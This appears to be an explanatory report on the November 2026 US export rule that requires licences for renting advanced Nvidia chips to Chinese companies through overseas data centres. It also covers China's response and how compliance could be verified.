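Solid-state transformers avoid electrical steel and suit the 800-volt direct-current racks that Nvidia plans to introduce from 2027. In February 2026 the American start-up Heron Power announced plans for a factory that could make 40 gigawatts of them a year. Operators do not yet know whether the electronics will last as long as conventional transformers, which often work for 30 years or more. The first products take in only about 34,500 volts, so a large data centre on a transmission line would still need a conventional power transformer at its substation.

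## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

US export controls stop Chinese companies from importing some Nvidia chips, but the companies have been able to rent those chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that requires a licence for many of these rentals. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, so the rule also tested whether China would withhold minerals in response to a new chip control.

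### Renting chips instead of importing them

A company that rents computing power sends its data and programs over the internet to a data centre, which runs the programs and sends back the results. An engineer in Hangzhou can train a model on chips in Malaysia and download the finished weights without the chips ever entering China.

This was legal because BIS did not count it as an export. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover the supply of computing power through the cloud, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025 it warned that suppliers could need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for Chinese weapons or military-intelligence work, but ordinary commercial training stayed legal.

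BIS did not estimate how much computing power restricted companies rent abroad, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. A Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies between early 2025 and November 2026. At $35,000 per chip, roughly what an H200 and its share of a server cost in China in late 2025, each billion would buy:

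$1 billion ÷ $35,000 ≈ 28,600 chips

That is nearly three times the 10,000 or so H200s that each of several large Chinese companies had received under licence by early November.

Unlike renting, diversion is illegal. Chips sold for an approved place or buyer end up with a prohibited one. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and a co-author estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to give much indication of whether smuggling was a minor or major source of supply.

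### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips in other countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely cut off. Most other countries would have had a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027:

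790 million ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Small orders and approved data-centre operators would not have counted towards the quota. But the Bureau of Industry and Security would have let operators from allied countries place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and would have required them to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models.

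Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, shortly before most of the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to publish one. Meanwhile, the old rule remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the old rule.

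The Diffusion Rule would have affected Chinese renters only indirectly, by keeping data centres in countries such as Malaysia smaller. Its replacement targets the Chinese customers directly and sets no national quotas. This is less likely to annoy friendly governments, but it is harder to enforce, because counting the chips in a country is easier than finding out who uses them.

### What the new rule requires

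The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual public consultation beforehand, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this does not change which chips the rule covers.

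| Part of the rule | What it restricts | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres with Chinese customers | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP | Commercial recommender systems |
| Five countries | Shipping advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent |
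| Chip factories | Making and packaging advanced processors for designers that BIS has not approved | Designers can still prove that a chip is not for data centres, but in fewer ways |

The first part requires a licence to supply the chips if the supplier knows that the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the limit. It does not ban renting directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the requirement to data centres "wherever located", although CyberScoop describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries. As with chip sales, the requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

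An operator may also need a licence after the chips arrive. If it bought them for Thai customers and later wants to rent a large number to a Chinese company, it has to apply first. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year or two.

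BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many it approves. Oddly, this also means that under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company that wants to install its own H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, while a Malaysian company that wants to rent H200s to it gets case-by-case review.

Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators may therefore worry about past contracts as well as future ones.

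Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show each user. BIS exempted commercial ones because it does not think they pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run large social media and shopping services outside China. It applies only to computing power used exclusively for these systems and carries reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The same chips could train a language model, so someone would have to check what the customer is running.

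BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for this. The rule also restores older licence requirements for countries in several other groups, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

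The exception gives American operators an advantage in the five countries. Microsoft can expand a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft still appears to be subject to the limit on Chinese customers, which is a separate requirement.

The rule's section on chip factories covers Chinese companies that have chips made abroad. Since January 2025, factories such as TSMC's have had to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. BIS has now given designers from countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Huawei's purchase of TSMC wafers through an intermediary shows why BIS wants more control over these orders.

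### What a customer can do with 12 million TPP

The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The figure is about 333 for a newer chip with a TPP of 36,000, such as Nvidia's B200. Nvidia usually sells these chips in servers of eight.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
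| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

These are small numbers for a leading AI company. Huawei's Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, more than 100 times the limit. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would perform:

757 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

The 757 chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A customer could still use them to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The 757 chips could do the same work in about five months, but V3 is now far behind the best models.

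The limit is less restrictive for a company that only wants to run a model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Two H100 servers have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, so 94 servers could hold 47 copies. TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, as with the H20, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it reads memory 43% faster.

The limit covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share work and data as a unit. Training needs constant communication between chips, so a company would gain little by spreading a training run over unconnected sites. Copies of a finished model can work separately, so a Chinese company might be able to serve its foreign users from several small, unconnected data centres without needing a licence for any of them. It is less clear how an operator should count several small Chinese customers at one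 site, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on how BIS adds up computing power.

The rule should hurt Chinese training more than Chinese services abroad. The timing added to the harm, because Nvidia announced the halt in licensed Hopper shipments to China one day after BIS released the text. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that a long halt would speed up the move to domestic chips. That is plausible for chips used to run models, but Huawei cannot quickly make many more chips while it lacks fast memory.

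### Treasury, Commerce and Megaspeed

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council had written this one and directed its release. The announcement came during a public dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips.

US officials have been looking into whether Megaspeed illegally diverted advanced chips to China. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Two days later Megaspeed said it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

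CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is the reported value of the deals, not an estimate of how much was diverted. Before November 2026, Megaspeed could legally rent chips in its overseas data centres to Chinese customers for ordinary commercial work, so even a very large business with Chinese customers would not prove that it had broken the law. But shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal.

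Trump said that one side in the disagreement between the departments wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup with China", and he called both views acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose oversight of chip exports had drawn criticism.

The Megaspeed affair probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Officials could hardly have written 132 pages of regulation in a few days, and in January the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to cloud access. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying that the Commerce Department was completing the rule and could use it to answer its critics. That account is hard to reconcile with the statement that Treasury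 and the National Security Council wrote the rule, unless they took over a Commerce draft.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. His resignation weakened the main opponent of tighter controls. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Huang and Nvidia had been "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations called that argument into question. The setback may be temporary, since Huang was chief executive again by the end of November, when Tao reported that he was due to testify to Congress that week.

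Koren also expected the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting one company would. This is probably right, since Chinese customers could have moved from Megaspeed to another cloud company. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) also welcomed the rule, although the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called it only "an important step".

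### How Beijing responded

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal business between Chinese and foreign companies. It warned of countermeasures but did not specify any, according to EconoTimes. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

Two days later Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting of about an hour. Ng quotes Trump telling Xi that while the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". The Shenzhen talks produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The two governments were still negotiating the details of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side.

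China could then have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States end on 27 November as scheduled. Instead, on 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). China had responded more harshly to earlier controls. It banned those mineral sales one day after the December 2024 rule on HBM and announced its broadest rare-earth controls ten days after the subsidiaries rule of September 2025.

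An agreement from before the rule may explain much of this restraint. Bessent said in September that the two governments would extend the truce by two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). On 9 November, a week before the rule, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by two months, and on 24 November it announced another extension of the same length. If Beijing had already promised both extensions, the second shows that it kept its word despite the rule, which is weaker evidence of restraint than a new decision not to respond. Still, China chose not to use the rule as a reason to break the agreement.

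Beijing also had very little to lose by waiting. Existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences, which is after both of China's mineral deadlines in January. By then Chinese officials may know whether BIS plans to approve many applications, and in the meantime they can use the threat of a cut-off as leverage in trade talks. Retaliating in November would have given up that leverage before the rule had stopped much business.

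China's own chip policy gave the government another reason for restraint. Beijing was already withholding approval for large imports of H200s and telling companies to prefer domestic chips for running models. The rule makes foreign chips harder to rent, which also pushes Chinese companies toward domestic ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Beijing had allowed some H200 imports for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and the rule restricts training most.

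The earlier agreement and the small downside of waiting together explain the extension most convincingly, so it is poor evidence that China has accepted the rule. The deadlines of 10 and 27 January will be a better test, because Beijing will have to decide on its mineral controls with the rule already in force.

The rule also makes it harder to argue that fear of losing minerals had stopped Washington from introducing major controls. Trump may have wanted something to bargain with, since Reuters notes that he had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings with Beijing. If so, he does not appear to have traded the rule for anything in Shenzhen. Pressure at home is a simpler explanation, since the administration faced the Megaspeed dispute and Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress.

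That pressure continued after the summit. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. According to Tao, Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected both parties to support new chip legislation in the next Congress. Each new measure would give Beijing another reason to reconsider its restraint.

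### Who will check the data centres?

BIS now has to watch customers in data centres around the world as well as shipments. Avellar and Grunewald found that it was already struggling to enforce existing rules with a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business took in every nine hours in the quarter to October 2026.

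Much of the work will therefore fall to companies. A supplier breaks the new rule only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but under BIS guidance it cannot protect itself by avoiding information, and it must ask questions when there are warning signs. Nvidia and server makers are generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew of a plan to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are responsible under US law, but American prosecutors may need another government to extradite them.

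Avellar and Grunewald compare compliance checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. They rate in-person inspections as highly effective, but these take a lot of staff time, and the Super Micro case shows that a determined company can deceive inspectors. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake.

They also rate location checks based on response time as highly effective. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

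maximum distance = 200 kilometres × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within about 400 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer because the signal can't be sped up. Slow networks can make a chip look suspicious even when it is where it should be, so the trusted servers need to be fairly close to the data centres.

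The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on advanced chips. The requirement could make American chips harder to sell in China, where the internet regulator questioned Nvidia over alleged tracking features in the H20. The checks also reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse that haven't been switched on yet.

Location checks would help much more against smuggling than against unlicensed renting. A location check on a chip in Malaysia returns the same result whether the chip's user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. To enforce the limit of 12 million TPP, BIS needs to know who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing power each one gets.

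Chip exporters and cloud companies can search corporate records for hidden Chinese owners, and auditors can compare a provider's contracts with the capacity it actually supplies. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as only moderately effective. Capacity audits would be new to export control, and they would be fairly intrusive because the auditor would need to see commercial records that customers expect to stay private. BIS could accredit outside auditors, but it does not yet have a system for doing so.
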